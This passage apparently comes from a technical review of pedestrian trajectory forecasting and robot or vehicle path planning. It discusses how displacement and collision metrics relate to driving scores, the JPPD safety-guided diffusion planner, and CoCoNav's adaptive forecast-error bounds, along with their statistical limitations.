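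Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, found something similar for VaVAM, a network that plans from camera images. In simulated drives that ended in a collision, its plans were a median of 1.2 m from the human path, compared with 2.0 m in completed drives. This closeness need not have caused the crashes, since a drive that ends in a crash may be shorter and so leave less time to drift from the human path.

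The same paper has stronger evidence that displacement error doesn't capture how well a vehicle drives. Zhang and colleagues smoothed each plan between its start and end points to make it easier for the vehicle to follow. This changed VaVAM's ADE by only 3 cm but raised its driving score from 23.1 to 39.6. For UniAD, another planner, ADE worsened by 3 cm, but the driving score rose from 27.8 to 37.3.

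A collision measure can also predict driving performance poorly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight driving methods on two benchmarks. A collision score for the planned paths, calculated without letting the vehicle drive, had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the driving score in simulation, compared with 0.83 for a score that measures progress along the route. With eight methods, 0.45 could easily be chance, and the driving score penalises slow driving, which favours the progress measure. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fewer collisions on a fixed dataset mean better driving.

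### Safety guidance during planning

A safety rule can also act when the vehicle plans its path. It does so in JPPD, the joint diffusion model by Wu and Yu, in which the paths of the robot and up to 12 other road users can influence each other at every refinement step. A second network estimates the probability $P(x,k)$ that somebody will occupy place $x$ at future step $k$. The safety cost is

$$U=\sum_k s\big(P(x_k,k)-p_{\max}\big)+\sum_{k,i}s\big(R_i-\lVert x_k-o_{i,k}\rVert\big),$$

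where $x_k$ is the robot's position, $o_{i,k}$ that of road user $i$, and $R_i$ the distance that the robot should keep from them. The function $s$ is a smooth version of the hinge. The first term keeps the robot out of places that are probably occupied, and the second keeps it away from each predicted person. No term concerns the distance between two pedestrians.

The gradient of $U$ acts only in the later refinement steps, because early positions are too noisy for distances to be very informative. The robot then selects one of several generated plans, drives the first part of it and plans again. These are the collision rates in randomised simulations, with about 1,000 episodes per version.

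| Version | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Separate forecasting and planning | 0.8% |
| Joint generation, no safety guidance | 2.6% |
| Joint generation, fixed repulsion | 1.0% |
| Joint generation, learned safety guidance | 0.4% |

Joint generation alone did not make the robot safer. Without guidance, the joint model collided about three times as often as the separate system, which apparently had its own repulsion rule. Guidance reduced the joint model's collisions from about 26 episodes to four. That is only about four fewer than the separate system had, too small a difference to be convincing. In a harder test with bottlenecks, blind corners and crossings, the full method had a collision rate of 0.9%, compared with 2.4% for the separate system. Near misses fell from 14.8 to 7.2 per 100 episodes.

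On a real robot, JPPD completed 191 of 200 trials and collided in three, all in scenes with moving obstacles. Wu and Yu stress that the guidance makes safe paths more likely but doesn't guarantee them, and recommend adding a final check that can reject an unsafe movement.

### Bounds on the forecast error

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, build such a check into a robot's planner. The robot uses an ordinary pedestrian forecaster and keeps measuring how wrong it is:

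1. The forecaster, which Guo and colleagues trained on ETH/UCY, predicts a path for each person.
2. Once people have moved, the system compares their positions with its earlier forecasts and adjusts a bound $q$ on the error, separately for each number of steps ahead.
3. The planner proposes a path. Coming too close to people raises its cost but is not forbidden, so the planner can always find a path.
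4. A separate check accepts the path only if it keeps a safe distance from every forecast position, with $q$ as an extra margin.
5. If the path fails, the system checks a set of manoeuvres such as slowing, turning and stopping. If none of them passes, the robot brakes and records that it had no certified option.

The main part of the bound follows the rule

$$q_{\text{new}}=q_{\text{old}}+\eta\,(e-\delta),$$

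where $e$ is 1 if the last error exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise, $\delta$ is the share of errors that may do so, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\delta=0.1$, a miss raises the bound by $0.9\eta$ and a success lowers it by $0.1\eta$, so the bound stays level when one forecast in ten misses. A further term raises it faster if misses accumulate.

The bound applies to the combined forecast error for everyone in view, which is the square root of the sum of squared errors. If the forecasts for 12 people are each wrong by 0.3 m, the combined error is 1.04 m. A bound that covers this error adds at least 1.04 m to the distance the robot keeps from each person. The robot therefore keeps farther from people as the crowd grows, even if the forecasts are no worse.

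Guo and colleagues prove that the share of time steps in which the robot comes too close to somebody is at most

$$\delta+r_T+\text{(share of steps with an untracked person or no certified option)}.$$

The term $r_T$ shrinks slowly towards zero as the number of steps $T$ grows. If a tuning constant in its formula is 1, $r_T$ is still about 0.2 after 3,000 steps. The last term also weakens the guarantee in dense crowds, where the guarantee matters most, because the robot often has no certified option there.

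In simulations with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians, CoCoNav reached its goal in at least 80% of trials in every setting and collided in at most 10%, according to the main results. An earlier method that treats its error bounds as strict limits also had few collisions, but it was so cautious that it often ran out of time. Against eight oncoming pedestrians, the earlier method took 102 seconds on average, compared with CoCoNav's 39. Each setting had only ten trials, and even zero collisions in ten trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%. For one setting, the paper gives a collision rate of 10% in one table and 20% in another.

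The check in step 4 raised the robot's average closest distance to a pedestrian from 0.52 m to 0.56 m and added about two seconds to the journey. Overlap between two forecast pedestrians doesn't affect this check, because the error bound depends only on how far each forecast is from the person's real position. A collision penalty in the forecaster would help CoCoNav only if it made the forecasts more accurate.

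### Forecaster, planner or both?

The main protection against hitting people should be in the planner, which has access to the vehicle's size, speed and intended path and can keep a larger distance without changing the forecast. A penalty in the forecaster has none of this information, and it can hide a real danger by lowering its predicted probability.

However, a planner can't prepare for a future that the forecaster never generates, and it can't easily work out which of several people's predicted paths belong to the same future. A safety objective in the forecaster can help by removing paths through walls and impossible overlaps between bodies, provided that it keeps the variety of futures and doesn't understate the probability of real risks. Crowd simulation and building design may use the generated paths directly, with no vehicle or planner, so the forecaster itself has to avoid collisions.

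Leaving the vehicle out of the forecaster's safety objective is safer. Yadav and Meisen (2026) argue in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* that joint forecasts assume "idealized cooperation" and make the vehicle's own predicted path unreliable when others behave unexpectedly. They predict the vehicle's path separately and train the model on situations its own mistakes lead to. Compared with training on recorded data alone, this approach reduced collisions by up to 27% on one driving dataset and 79.5% on another, but the comparison doesn't show how much the separation contributed.

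A forecaster could also learn which errors matter to a vehicle. The metrics by Ivanovic and Pavone and by Shridhar and colleagues both have gradients, so either could be part of a training loss. The first, with the weighting described above, would mainly teach a forecaster to avoid false alarms, while the second would teach it not to miss people in the vehicle's way.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues replaced only the training loss of existing forecasters with their calibration loss, connected the forecasters to a robot's planner in 268 scenarios from ETH/UCY, and report that the robot navigated better. Their loss has no term for collisions between pedestrians. Repeating the experiment with such a term would directly test whether penalizing those collisions makes the robot safer.
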